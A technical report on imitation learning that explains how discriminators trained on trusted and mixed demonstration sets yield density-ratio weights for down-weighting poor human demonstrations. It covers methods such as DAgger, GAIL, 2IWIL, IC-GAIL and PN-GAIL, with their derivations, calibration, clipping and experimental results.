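# Discriminators that score human demonstrations and advice, and how their scores down-weight poor data

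## Learning from demonstrations and advice of uneven quality

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill, such as controlling a robot, from records of someone performing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. Few drivers, for example, could write down a numerical score for good driving. A program that copies the records faithfully also copies the demonstrator's mistakes. One remedy is to train a discriminator, a classifier that scores each recorded action, and to give low-scoring actions less weight in training.

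A *state* describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as the position of a robot's joints and of the cup in front of it. An *action* is what the agent does next, and a *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions produced by someone doing the task. In teleoperation, a person steers the agent with a joystick or keyboard while a computer logs each state and the action that followed. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes this as the most direct way to obtain a demonstration. Many methods treat the log as an unordered collection of state-action pairs, written (s,a). The demonstrator does not have to be human. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, count any proficient agent as an "expert", and in many experiments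 the expert is a trained program.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning: the policy learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. Given M recorded pairs, training looks for the policy parameters θ that minimise the average loss

L(θ) = (1/M) Σ_j ℓ(s_j, a_j; θ).

For actions from a finite set, the usual loss on one pair is −log π_θ(a_j | s_j), which is large when the policy gives a low probability to the demonstrator's action. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, it is the squared distance between the recorded action and the policy's output. The factor 1/M weights every pair equally, regardless of who produced it or how well. Equal weighting is reasonable only if the demonstrator acts well throughout, and Santana lists this among the method's working assumptions.

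### Why small errors compound

A policy's actions affect which states it faces next, whereas a program that sorts photographs doesn't affect which photographs it will see. Suppose a driving policy turns late once, and the car ends up nearer the kerb than the demonstrator ever drove. The training data contain no examples from that position, so the policy's next action is likely to be worse and to take the car further off course. Researchers call this mismatch between the states in the data and the states the policy reaches *covariate shift*.

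Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic account of how bad this can get. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε on the states that the expert visits, the task lasts T steps, and each step costs at most 1. If errors had no effect on later states, the policy would make about Tε mistakes. But after a first error every remaining step may go wrong, so the total cost J obeys only

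J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε,

where π_E is the expert's policy. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is an extra cost of up to 10 where independent errors would give 0.1. The bound is tight, in that some problems do show quadratic growth.

A later paper, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), proved that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss can keep the growth of error linear in T without further help from the expert. The result assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that one policy serves for all time steps, and that the policy class contains the expert's policy. Human demonstrators fit these assumptions poorly. The paper also shows that quadratic growth is in general unavoidable for experts who vary their actions.

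Continuous actions can make the problem worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with task length, even in a physical system that is stable by itself. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that this is consistent with the milder guarantee, which depends on estimating the expert's policy more closely than is feasible in continuous control. These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues found that the error did not grow with task length for a simulated walking robot with continuous actions. However, the expert in that experiment was a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error on a numerical reward). *Pitfalls* also reports preliminary evidence that expert data with good coverage of the possible states avoids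 the problem, which is a reason to collect data where the learner goes wrong.

### Teaching while the system learns

Ross and colleagues built their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), on that idea. DAgger first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. The agent then runs this policy, the expert gives the correct action for each state the agent visited, and DAgger adds these state-action pairs to the dataset. It trains a new policy on the whole dataset and repeats the process. In early rounds, the agent may take the expert's action with probability β and its own otherwise, with β shrinking over time.

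The resulting guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, where ε now measures error on the states collected during training and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with T, but if one mistake ruins the rest of the task, u grows with T and the advantage over T²ε disappears. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on a platform game with a planning program as the expert, and it beat behaviour cloning on both.

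The guarantee takes the expert's labels as given, but people label badly under these conditions. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain why in *HG-DAgger*. When β is zero, the driver's steering has no effect on the car, so the driver loses the feedback that people rely on to steer. When β is above zero, control switches between driver and policy, which the driver feels as a lag and tends to overcorrect. In their variant, the person watches, takes over when the car enters an unsafe region, steers it back to safety and returns control, and only these recoveries enter the dataset.

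Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a task in which a car weaves between stationary vehicles. Each method began with a policy cloned from 10,000 labels and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, human takeover led to faster and steadier learning, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as β fell. They hypothesize that the human labels had deteriorated by then, which is consistent with the timing.

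A takeover can also come at the wrong moment. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that request the takeover themselves. If the person steps in too early, much of the recording shows behaviour that the policy already performs reliably. If they step in too late, the recording begins after things have gone wrong and may miss part of what the policy needed to learn. Both recordings can end in success, so Zhao and colleagues use the person's first few actions, rather than the outcome alone, to judge the timing and adjust when the robot asks for help. Undoing the robot's last motion suggests a late takeover, and doing what the policy would have done anyway suggests an early one. With the same number of expert actions, their full method produced more successful policies than the alternatives in most of the settings they evaluated.

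Teachers can give advice without specifying a complete action. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that learn from relative corrections ("a little further left"), evaluative feedback (marking behaviour as good or bad), and comparisons between attempts. Such advice lets people teach tasks they can judge but cannot perform well. Celemin and colleagues also warn that human teachers are inconsistent, make mistakes, and must keep adjusting as the learner's behaviour changes, so each adviser's reliability must be estimated.

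### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Interactive methods need a person available throughout training. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proposed GAIL, which learns from a fixed set of demonstrations and uses practice to make up for the expert's absence. Its training centres on a discriminator.

Its target is the policy's *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy visits each state-action pair:

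ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π).

The sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later visits less weight. Each valid occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy, so an agent that matches the expert's occupancy measure has matched the expert's policy. Behaviour cloning compares actions only in states that the expert visited, while matching occupancy measures also constrains which states the agent reaches, which addresses compounding error directly.

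Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and logs the resulting state-action pairs.
2. The discriminator d(s,a), a neural network with outputs between 0 and 1, trains to give high values to pairs from the expert and low values to pairs from the agent. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round; the formulas here use the now more common convention.)
3. The discriminator's output becomes a reward, r(s,a) = −log(1 − d(s,a)). A pair with d = 0.3 earns about 0.36, and one with d = 0.7 about 1.20.
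4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy so that high-reward pairs become more frequent.

In one formula, GAIL looks for the policy and discriminator that solve

min_π max_d E_expert[log d(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − d(s,a))] − λH(π).

The two expectations average over the expert's pairs and the agent's. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and λ ≥ 0 sets how strongly training favours randomness. For the best possible discriminator, the first two terms equal, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a distance-like quantity that is zero only when the two measures coincide. When they do, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere.

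Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a running humanoid, GAIL reached the expert's performance with every dataset size they tried, while behaviour cloning never passed 60% of it. Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one simple reaching task. GAIL took about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert by reinforcement learning had taken.

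Those experts were programs, and such results only partly carry over to people. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, two of which used human demonstrations. The best design choices for synthetic data were often not the best for human data. Regularisation, meaning techniques that stop a network from memorising its training examples, helped the discriminator more with human data, presumably because human recordings have more quirks to memorise. Two tasks give limited support for general rules, as Orsini and colleagues acknowledge, but the results are reason enough to doubt the practice of testing only on synthetic demonstrations.

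GAIL's discriminator separates the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's and treats all the expert's pairs as correct, so a perfectly trained agent would reproduce the expert's pauses and overshoots as often as they occurred. However, the same kind of classifier can also compare two sets of human data. Its output then estimates a density ratio, which is how much more often a pair occurs in one set than in the other.

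### How human data goes wrong

Some faults in demonstrations are handling errors. Santana mentions demonstrators who overshoot turns, hesitate, or move jerkily because the controls are too coarse. Other faults come from people's work habits. Orsini and colleagues point to operators who sit idle while they think, so that "do nothing" is by far the most common recorded action in some states. In their door-opening task, people sometimes stopped just before the door was fully open. In a hammering task, some demonstrations scored so low that Orsini and colleagues suspect they were failures.

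Operators differ in skill and get tired, so such faults are spread unevenly through a dataset. One operator's recordings may be cleaner than another's, and the fifth hour of a session may be worse than the first. Advice given during training adds late takeovers, overcorrections, and answers to the same question that change from day to day.

A small example shows the effect of weighting all such data equally. Ten operators each demonstrate how a robot should pick up a cup, and the computer logs ten state-action pairs per second. Nine of them close the gripper as soon as it reaches the handle. The tenth waits for two seconds and then closes it. For the state "gripper at the handle", the log holds 20 pairs with the action "wait", all from the tenth operator, and 10 with the action "close", one from each operator. Matching these frequencies minimises the logarithmic loss in behaviour cloning,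 so the policy gives waiting a probability of two thirds. If the robot always executes the most probable action, it waits. Nothing in the state changes, so it waits again and never picks up the cup.

The developer could discard the tenth demonstration. This would stop the freezing but also lose a good approach to the cup and a good grasp. Discarding a demonstration that contains an overshoot can be worse, because the recording may also show how to recover from it, and cloned policies have too few examples of recovery.

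With more data, decisive grasps would eventually outnumber the pauses, but the new recordings would also contain new mistakes. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that attempts on real robots also use up time, equipment, energy and often human effort.

The remaining option is to keep every pair but down-weight the poor ones by multiplying each pair's loss by a quality weight w(s,a). If each "wait" in the example has a tenth of the weight of each "close", the total weights become 2 for "wait" and 10 for "close", and the policy closes the gripper with probability five sixths. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe several similar methods, which adjust the expert's influence during training according to how reliable the data seem. This report focuses on down-weighting, which requires a score for every pair in the log. A discriminator can supply these scores.

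## How a classifier's output becomes a weight on the data

The cup example assumed that each "wait" should have a tenth of the weight of each "close". To derive such weights from data, the developer trains the discriminator on a small *trusted set*, which the developer assumes contains only good behaviour, and a larger *mixed set* of unknown and uneven quality. The discriminator learns to predict which set a state-action pair came from, and a simple formula converts its output into a weight.

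### The best possible discriminator

Let p_E(s,a) be the frequency of a pair in the trusted set (E stands for expert) and p_M(s,a) its frequency in the mixed set. Training draws equally many pairs from both sets. For each pair, the discriminator outputs d(s,a), its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the trusted set. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which equals −log d for a trusted pair and −log(1 − d) for a mixed one. Up to a constant factor, all occurrences of one particular pair together contribute

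−p_E log d − p_M log(1 − d)

to the average loss. A discriminator that can set its output for each pair independently minimises the total by minimising this expression pair by pair. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

p_E/d = p_M/(1 − d), and hence d = p_E/(p_E + p_M).

The second derivative is positive, so this is a minimum. The best output for a pair is therefore the share of its occurrences in the balanced training data that come from the trusted set. This result comes from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the adversarial training that GAIL builds on.

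Dividing d by 1 − d cancels the common denominator:

d/(1 − d) = p_E/p_M.

The right-hand side is the density ratio, which is above 1 for pairs that are more common in the trusted set and below 1 for pairs more common in the mixed set. There is no need to estimate the two frequencies separately, which would be very hard for high-dimensional data such as camera images.

### From ratio to weight

Ideally, the policy would minimise its average loss on expert behaviour, Σ p_E(s,a) ℓ(s,a), where the sum runs over all pairs. Multiplying and dividing by p_M turns this into an average over the mixed set:

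Σ p_E ℓ = Σ p_M · (p_E/p_M) · ℓ.

Statisticians call this *importance weighting*. The quality weight is therefore w(s,a) = d/(1 − d), and for N pairs from the mixed set the behaviour cloning loss becomes

L_w(θ) = (1/N) Σ_j w(s_j, a_j) ℓ(s_j, a_j; θ).

With exact weights and enough data, minimising this loss gives the same policy as cloning the expert, even though every training example comes from the mixed set.

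Two pairs illustrate the arithmetic:

| | Share of trusted set | Share of mixed set | d | w | Share of mixed set after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 8% | 2% | 0.80 | 4 | 8% |
| Pair B | 0.5% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.5% |

Among 1,000 mixed pairs, A occurs 20 times and B 50 times. After weighting, they count as 80 and 5 occurrences. If A and B are the only pairs recorded for a state, a policy cloned without weights chooses A's action with probability 29%, and the weighted policy chooses it with probability 94%. Using d itself as the weight would still rank A above B but understate the difference between them, and the policy would choose A's action only 78% of the time.

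If the classifier trains on different numbers of pairs from the two datasets, the odds d/(1 − d) need a correction. Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, multiply the odds by the ratio of the dataset sizes. If A occurs 80 times in 1,000 trusted pairs and 200 times in 10,000 mixed pairs, the odds are 0.4, and multiplying by 10 restores the weight of 4.

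Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, analysed how weighting the data affects the learner's performance. Suppose a fraction η of the demonstrations comes from the expert and the rest from a worse policy. A learner that clones them all with equal weights can fall short of the expert by about (1 − η) times the difference in performance between the expert and the worse policy, and more data of the same mix will not close this gap. Their importance-weighted method, ISW-BC, removes the gap, provided the discriminator's input features separate expert-like state-action pairs from the others well enough.

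A low weight doesn't always reflect on the action. The ratio is a product of two factors,

w(s,a) = [p_E(s)/p_M(s)] · [π_E(a|s)/π_M(a|s)],

where π_E and π_M are the action frequencies within a state. If the trusted demonstrators rarely visited a state, the first factor lowers the weight of every action there, including the right one. This does no harm to a policy that can fit each state separately, because only the relative weights within a state affect its choice. A network of limited size, however, will fit such states less closely.

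### Three things a score can measure

The discriminator estimates which dataset a pair came from. Whether its score relates to quality depends on the datasets, because this derivation doesn't involve quality. Researchers use such scores to estimate three quantities.

Pairs A and B illustrate *resemblance to a trusted set*. Treating this resemblance as a measure of quality assumes that the trusted set contains only good behaviour and shows the various good ways of acting in reasonable proportions. It also assumes that the two sets differ in how people acted, and not merely in, say, the camera that recorded them. Even then, the score is relative. Careless operators also do many things right, and a sensible action that is equally common in both sets has a weight of 1.

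GAIL's discriminator measures *distinguishability from the current agent*, because its comparison data come from the policy in training. A pair's score therefore changes as the agent learns. Suppose pair A makes up 8% of the expert's data. When the agent produces it 0.5% of the time, d is 0.94. When the agent matches the expert's 8%, d falls to 0.5, and if the agent overdoes it at 24%, d is 0.25. Such a score can be used to train the agent to do some things more often, assuming that all of the expert's behaviour is good. It can't be used to grade the expert's own data, because a high score on an expert's pair means only that the agent doesn't yet reproduce it as often as the expert does, whether the pair is a mistake or a skilful move.

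*Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses separate discriminators for the two comparisons. The method generates extra training data by running the policy inside a learned model of the environment, and one discriminator compares these data with the expert's. When the developer also has demonstrations of doubtful quality, the method adds a second discriminator to separate expert from suboptimal behaviour. The weights in the policy's loss depend on the outputs of both.

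In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) assume that a share α of the mixed set came from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones. They define a confidence score r(s,a) as the probability that a given state-action pair came from the optimal policy. If p_M is the pair's frequency in the mixed set, then by Bayes' rule its frequency under the optimal policy is r·p_M/α, so its importance weight is w = r/α.

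If the trusted set is a representative sample of optimal behaviour, the confidence score is r = α · d/(1 − d), where d is the discriminator's output and α has to be estimated separately. Pair A, with d = 0.8, has a confidence score of 1 if α is 0.25 but only 0.4 if α is 0.1. Here α can't be higher than 0.25, because r would then exceed 1. Wu and colleagues estimate α by averaging confidence labels over part of the mixed set. This requires the labels to be correct probabilities and the labelled pairs to be a random sample of the mixed set.

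"Optimal" in this definition describes where a pair came from. If good and bad demonstrators take an action equally often, its confidence score is α. With α = 0.25, a good reach towards the cup would score 0.25 because everyone reaches that way.

### Loss functions and calibration

The cross-entropy works in the derivation because it is a *proper* loss, which means its average is lowest when the output equals the true probability. Wu and colleagues note that the squared and exponential losses also qualify, once a suitable function has converted the network's raw output into a probability. The hinge loss, a common choice for classifiers, does not qualify because its best output depends only on which class is more likely. That output is enough to sort pairs into two classes, but it is the same for a pair with a true probability of 0.55 as for one with 0.95, and the correct weights for those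 pairs are 1.2 and 19.

Proper losses also differ in which errors they penalise most. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) shows that each loss corresponds to a particular way of measuring error in the density ratio. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (Zellinger, 2024) points out that the common losses favour accuracy at small ratios, although large ratios matter more in many applications. Cross-entropy penalises a small error at ratio w in proportion to 1/(w(1 + w)). It therefore penalises the same error about 180 times as heavily at an occurrence of pair B as at an occurrence of pair A, even though the error distorts the policy's loss equally in both places. Zellinger designed losses that favour accuracy at large ratios, and they did better on average in 484 tasks that adapted models to new kinds of text, images and sensor signals,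 though none of the tasks involved demonstrations.

A proper loss guarantees correct probabilities only for the ideal discriminator, so a real one needs to be checked for *calibration*. In a balanced test sample, about 80% of the pairs with an output near 0.8 should come from the trusted set. A discriminator can rank pairs perfectly and still fail this check, and the weight formula magnifies the errors. The slope of d/(1 − d) is (1 + w)², so an error of 0.01 in d changes the weight of pair A by about 0.25 and that of pair B by only 0.012. Near 1, outputs of 0.98 and 0.99 give weights of 49 and 99. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of ratio estimation across the sciences, accepts a classifier-like score as a ratio only after separate calibration checks.

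Some other checks are easy to run. The weights should average 1 over the mixed set, because Σ p_M · (p_E/p_M) = Σ p_E = 1. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) also recommends testing whether the weighted comparison data reproduce the target data, and whether separately trained classifiers agree.

Imperfect weights can still be useful. Grover and colleagues used a learned simulator to predict how well a policy would perform. Weighting the simulated data with a classifier halved the prediction error on three control tasks.

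### Overlap, variance and clipping

Weighting can only rescale examples that are in the mixed set. If a pair occurs in expert behaviour but never in the mixed set, the true ratio is infinite, but there is no example to apply it to. Poor overlap also makes supplementary data less useful. In Li and colleagues' guarantee for ISW-BC, N_S supplementary demonstrations are equivalent to about N_S/μ expert ones, where μ is the largest density ratio between the expert and the policy behind the supplementary data, taken over the expert's pairs. With μ = 20, a thousand supplementary demonstrations add about as much as fifty from the expert.

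The training loss does not constrain the discriminator where neither dataset has examples, so its output there is extrapolation. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* also describes a "density chasm", in which two datasets lie so far apart that hardly any data fall between them. A classifier can then separate the datasets almost perfectly while learning very little about the size of the density ratio.

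*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026), which is about training language models on preferred and rejected answers, keeps the ratio finite by replacing the denominator p_M with a blend, κp_E + (1 − κ)p_M. The ratio can then never exceed 1/κ. Li and colleagues also bound the ratio, by comparing the trusted set with the union of both sets. They train the policy on that union too, so in theory the weights still recover the expert's behaviour exactly.

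Finite weights can still be too uneven. Suppose 990 of 1,000 pairs have a weight of 0.5 and the other ten have a weight of 50. The ten pairs then carry about half the total weight, and the effective sample size, by the standard measure (Σw)²/Σw², is about 39. The policy will therefore learn any quirks in those ten pairs. For this reason, *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) treats the accuracy of the ratio and the stability of the weights as separate requirements, and argues that each is useless without the other.

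The most common remedy is clipping, which replaces any weight above a limit C with C. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, clip weights to the range from 0.001 to 2. (They give each demonstration a single weight, so the good parts of a flawed demonstration lose weight along with the bad ones.) In their error bound, sampling error grows in proportion to C, and the discriminator's error is multiplied by (1 + C)², which is 9 for C = 2 and 121 for C = 10. But a low limit introduces bias. For example, clipping at 2 halves the weight of pair A, so its advantage over pair B after weighting falls from 16:1 to 8:1.

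If a share α of the mixed set comes from the same behaviour as the trusted set, the true ratio can't exceed 1/α. An upper limit of at least 1/α therefore causes no bias, and Pandian and Baheri conclude that their guarantee need not depend on how much of the data is bad. But with an upper limit of C = 2, this holds only if at least half the mixed set is good. In their experiments, the policy kept more than half its performance in most cases even when 100% of the demonstrations were corrupted. The theory doesn't explain that result, because the mixed set then contained no clean demonstrations to weight more heavily.

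Li and colleagues clip weights at 5 on video games, and in one setting they also raise all weights below 0.2 to 0.2. Grover and colleagues describe a gentler option, which is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights of pairs A and B become 2 and 0.32. The best choice depends on how accurate the discriminator is and how much data there is.

### Overconfidence on small datasets

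Trusted sets are usually small, because someone has to vouch for every demonstration in them, and a large network can memorise them. It then outputs nearly 1 for every trusted pair and nearly 0 for every pair that occurs only in the mixed set. The training cross-entropy is very low, but the weights on the mixed set collapse towards zero. Li and colleagues prove this for a discriminator that stores a separate value for each pair. A good pair missing from the trusted set then gets a weight of exactly zero, and the weighted policy is identical to one cloned from the trusted set alone.

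Some losses make the problem worse because they have no lower bound. One method estimates the ratio directly by minimising its mean square over the mixed set minus twice its mean over the trusted set. A flexible network can push its estimate towards infinity at the exact points in the trusted set and keep it low everywhere else, so the loss falls without limit. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls this "train-loss hacking", and *Alpha-divergence loss function for neural density ratio estimation* (2024) traces it to the missing lower bound. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on confidence labels, its estimated loss sometimes became negative, which is impossible for the true loss, and they had to add a correction to prevent overfitting.

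Stopping training early helps, and Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training a discriminator to completion on a finite dataset. Li and colleagues instead add a gradient penalty, which discourages the output from changing abruptly between similar inputs. A mixed pair that closely resembles a trusted one then gets a similar score. On video games, they also found that a discriminator with its own image-processing network did worse than one that used the policy's image features, and they suspect that the separate network had fitted irrelevant background details.

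## Scores learned from a few human quality labels

A project with many uneven demonstrators may have no demonstrations good enough for a trusted set. People can instead score a small sample of the mixed set, and a classifier trained on those scores can score the rest. It is often easier to judge a performance than to give a good one. Wu and colleagues give the example of basketball fans, who can recognise good play without being able to play well themselves.

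### The mixture model and 2IWIL

With α as the optimal share, Wu and colleagues' model of the mixed set is

p(s,a) = α p_opt(s,a) + (1 − α) p_non(s,a).

Here p_opt and p_non are a pair's frequencies under the optimal policy and under the other policies combined. Each label is a confidence score r(s,a), which splits the pair's frequency p into an optimal part, r·p = α p_opt, and a non-optimal part, (1 − r)·p = (1 − α) p_non. If a pair occurs 50 times with a score of 0.2, 10 occurrences count as coming from the optimal policy and 40 from the others.

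Their first method, 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning), works as follows:

1. Estimate α as the average of the labels.
2. Train a classifier on the labelled and unlabelled pairs.
3. Use the classifier to predict the missing scores.
4. Run GAIL on all the pairs, with a weight of r/α on each demonstrated pair.

Unlabelled pairs can help in step 2 because only part of the classifier's loss depends on the labels. Let g be the classifier's raw output, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−g)) turns into a score. The loss is ℓ(g) = log(1 + e^(−g)) if the pair is optimal and ℓ(−g) if it is not. A pair with score r counts as r optimal examples and 1 − r non-optimal ones, so its loss is

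r ℓ(g) + (1 − r) ℓ(−g) = r[ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)] + ℓ(−g).

The last term doesn't contain the label. Wu and colleagues therefore average the first term over the n_c labelled pairs and the last term over all n pairs:

R(g) = (1/n_c) Σ_labelled r[ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)] + (1/n) Σ_all ℓ(−g).

They call this the semi-confidence risk. If the labelled pairs are a random sample of the mixed set, this risk equals the ordinary classification loss on average, and the unlabelled pairs usually make the estimate less noisy.

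With the scores filled in, step 4 solves

min_π max_d E_p[(r/α) log d(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − d(s,a))].

This is GAIL's objective without the entropy term and with the weighted mixed set in place of expert data. If the scores are correct, the agent learns to match p_opt.

### Matching the whole mixture

An error in a predicted score becomes an error in a weight, and 2IWIL has no later step that could correct it. Wu and colleagues' second method, IC-GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning with imperfect demonstration and confidence), avoids this problem by not predicting scores at all. It compares the mixed set with a blend of the agent's behaviour and the non-optimal behaviour:

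p′ = α p_π + (1 − α) p_non.

The non-optimal part is the same in p and p′, so the two can be equal only if the agent's behaviour p_π equals p_opt. Nobody has a separate sample of non-optimal behaviour, but labelled pairs with a weight of 1 − r can stand in for one. The discriminator then maximises

E_p[log d] + α E_π[log(1 − d)] + E_labelled[(1 − r) log(1 − d)].

The unlabelled pairs contribute only to the first term, which needs no scores.

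The drawback is that the agent supplies only a fraction α of the blend, so when α is small, p′ and the reward hardly change as the agent improves. For example, pair A from the earlier table makes up 8% of expert behaviour and 2% of the mixed set. When the agent produces the pair 0.5% of the time, an ideal discriminator in 2IWIL gives it a reward of 2.83, which falls to 0.69 once the agent matches the expert. In IC-GAIL with an α of 0.1, the reward falls only from 0.96 to 0.69. The agent learns more slowly because this signal is much weaker.

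As a remedy, Wu and colleagues give the agent a share of at least 0.7 in the blend, whatever α is, and shrink the non-optimal part accordingly. This biases the objective. When α is one third and the agent's share is 0.7, the agent matches the mixture exactly if its behaviour is about 48% optimal and 52% non-optimal. At a share of 1, the method becomes ordinary GAIL and copies the whole mixed set.

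### Results with simulated labellers

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on five simulated movement tasks, with five random seeds each. They trained an optimal policy by reinforcement learning and saved two weaker versions from earlier in its training. The three policies supplied equal numbers of state-action pairs, so α was about one third. A random 20% of the pairs received labels, between 4 and 500 depending on the task. The scores came from a classifier that Wu and colleagues had trained beforehand on the demonstration data, not from people.

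2IWIL and IC-GAIL both clearly outperformed ordinary GAIL on the same pairs. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but generally ended with better policies, and it came close to the optimal policy in four tasks. The theory doesn't explain this success, because IC-GAIL's objective is biased. Weighting also helped when GAIL had only the labelled pairs, but there were too few of them to reach optimal performance. Adding unlabelled pairs improved both methods.

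The gain was smaller on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. Wu and colleagues suspect that the labels contained too little information, because weighted GAIL trained on the labelled pairs alone scored only 0.2 on that task, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the optimal one. It scored at least 0.4 on the other tasks. The number of labels can't fully explain the difference, since Walker2d had 400 and three of the other tasks had 120 or fewer.

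To imitate careless labellers, Wu and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the scores on Ant-v2, a four-legged robot. Both methods still performed well. This is expected when the errors average zero, because the labels enter the semi-confidence risk linearly, so overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel.

A human labeller would find the task harder than this test suggests. They would have to give a probability for a single state-action pair, which in these tasks is a list of joint positions, velocities and motor commands at one instant. Also, a sensible action that all the demonstrators take equally often should score only α, here one third, but most people would presumably rate it much higher.

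### Scores as probabilities and scores as grades

The difference between a probability and a grade matters for a criticism of 2IWIL. *PN-GAIL* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that 2IWIL over-rewards common mistakes. In its example, demonstrators choose between two actions in the same state. The first action scores 0.2 and the second 0.8, but demonstrators choose the first five times as often. The first action's total weight is proportional to 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the second, so the discriminator treats the worse action as more expert-like.

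If the scores are the probabilities that Wu and colleagues define, this is correct, because the optimal policy itself takes the first action 56% of the time and 2IWIL should copy it. The example shows a fault only if the scores are grades of how good each action is. But people asked for a "confidence score" may well give grades.

PN-GAIL (positive-negative GAIL) counts each demonstrated pair partly as a good example and partly as a bad one. Its discriminator maximises

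E_p[r log d] + E_p[(1 − r) log(1 − d)] + E_π[log(1 − d)].

With an ideal discriminator, PN-GAIL's reward for a pair can't exceed −log(1 − r), however common the pair is, while 2IWIL's reward has no such limit. In the example, the limit is 0.22 for the first action and 1.61 for the second. If this were the only state, the ideal agent would choose the second action 72% of the time under PN-GAIL and 44% under 2IWIL. PN-GAIL favours highly scored actions more strongly than the optimal policy in the mixture model does, so it is better suited to scores that are grades than to scores that are probabilities.

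Liu and colleagues also found a weakness in the semi-confidence risk. If 20% of the pairs have labels, any labelled pair with a score above 0.2 has a negative coefficient on ℓ(−g). The classifier can then lower its loss by raising its output for that pair indefinitely, while the unlabelled pairs pull the other outputs down. As a result, the predicted scores are too high for labelled pairs and too low for unlabelled ones. To correct this, Liu and colleagues add a balancing term that is zero on average, and clip the combined contribution of the correction terms to a narrow range around zero. The average error of the predicted scores fell from 0.213 to 0.056 on Ant and from 0.132 to 0.014 on Walker2d. The improvement was smaller on Swimmer, which had only five labels, with the error falling from 0.362 to 0.286.

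In Liu and colleagues' experiments, PN-GAIL had the highest returns (total reward per attempt) on all six tasks. Five of the tasks used the demonstrations and scores published with 2IWIL. On Walker2d, neither 2IWIL nor IC-GAIL did better than ordinary GAIL, although Wu and colleagues had reported a modest gain. Liu and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations' low average score explains the difference.

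The sixth task was to swing up a pendulum, with four times as many pairs from a mediocre policy as from the optimal one. The scores were rescaled rewards, which are grades rather than probabilities, so the test favoured PN-GAIL's approach. In the comparison with methods based on rankings, PN-GAIL's average return was −466, about two thirds of the way from a random policy's −1,201 to the optimal policy's −117. CAIL, one of the ranking methods, reached −698.

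In a harder test on Ant, mediocre pairs outnumbered optimal ones by ten to one. PN-GAIL averaged 2,960, CAIL 2,337 and the optimal policy 4,272. The standard deviations for PN-GAIL and CAIL were 851 and 735, so the difference between them is uncertain. On the original Ant data, PN-GAIL performed almost as well with 1% of the data labelled (six labels) as with 20%. It also worked with random noise in the pendulum scores.

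### Labels from a related environment

Labels are sometimes easier to collect in another environment, such as a simulator, or on a simpler robot. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022) train a score predictor in a labelled source environment and adapt it to an unlabelled target environment. The two environments may describe states and actions with different variables, so the predictor can't be applied directly.

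Training has three stages. First, an encoder network converts source pairs into features, and a decoder network learns to predict the labels from them. Next, a new encoder for the target environment learns to produce features that a discriminator can't distinguish from source features. Other discriminators compare the sequences of predicted scores, to make the encoder less likely to align good behaviour in one environment with bad behaviour in the other. Finally, the target encoder and the original decoder together score the target demonstrations, and these scores weight the demonstrations during imitation.

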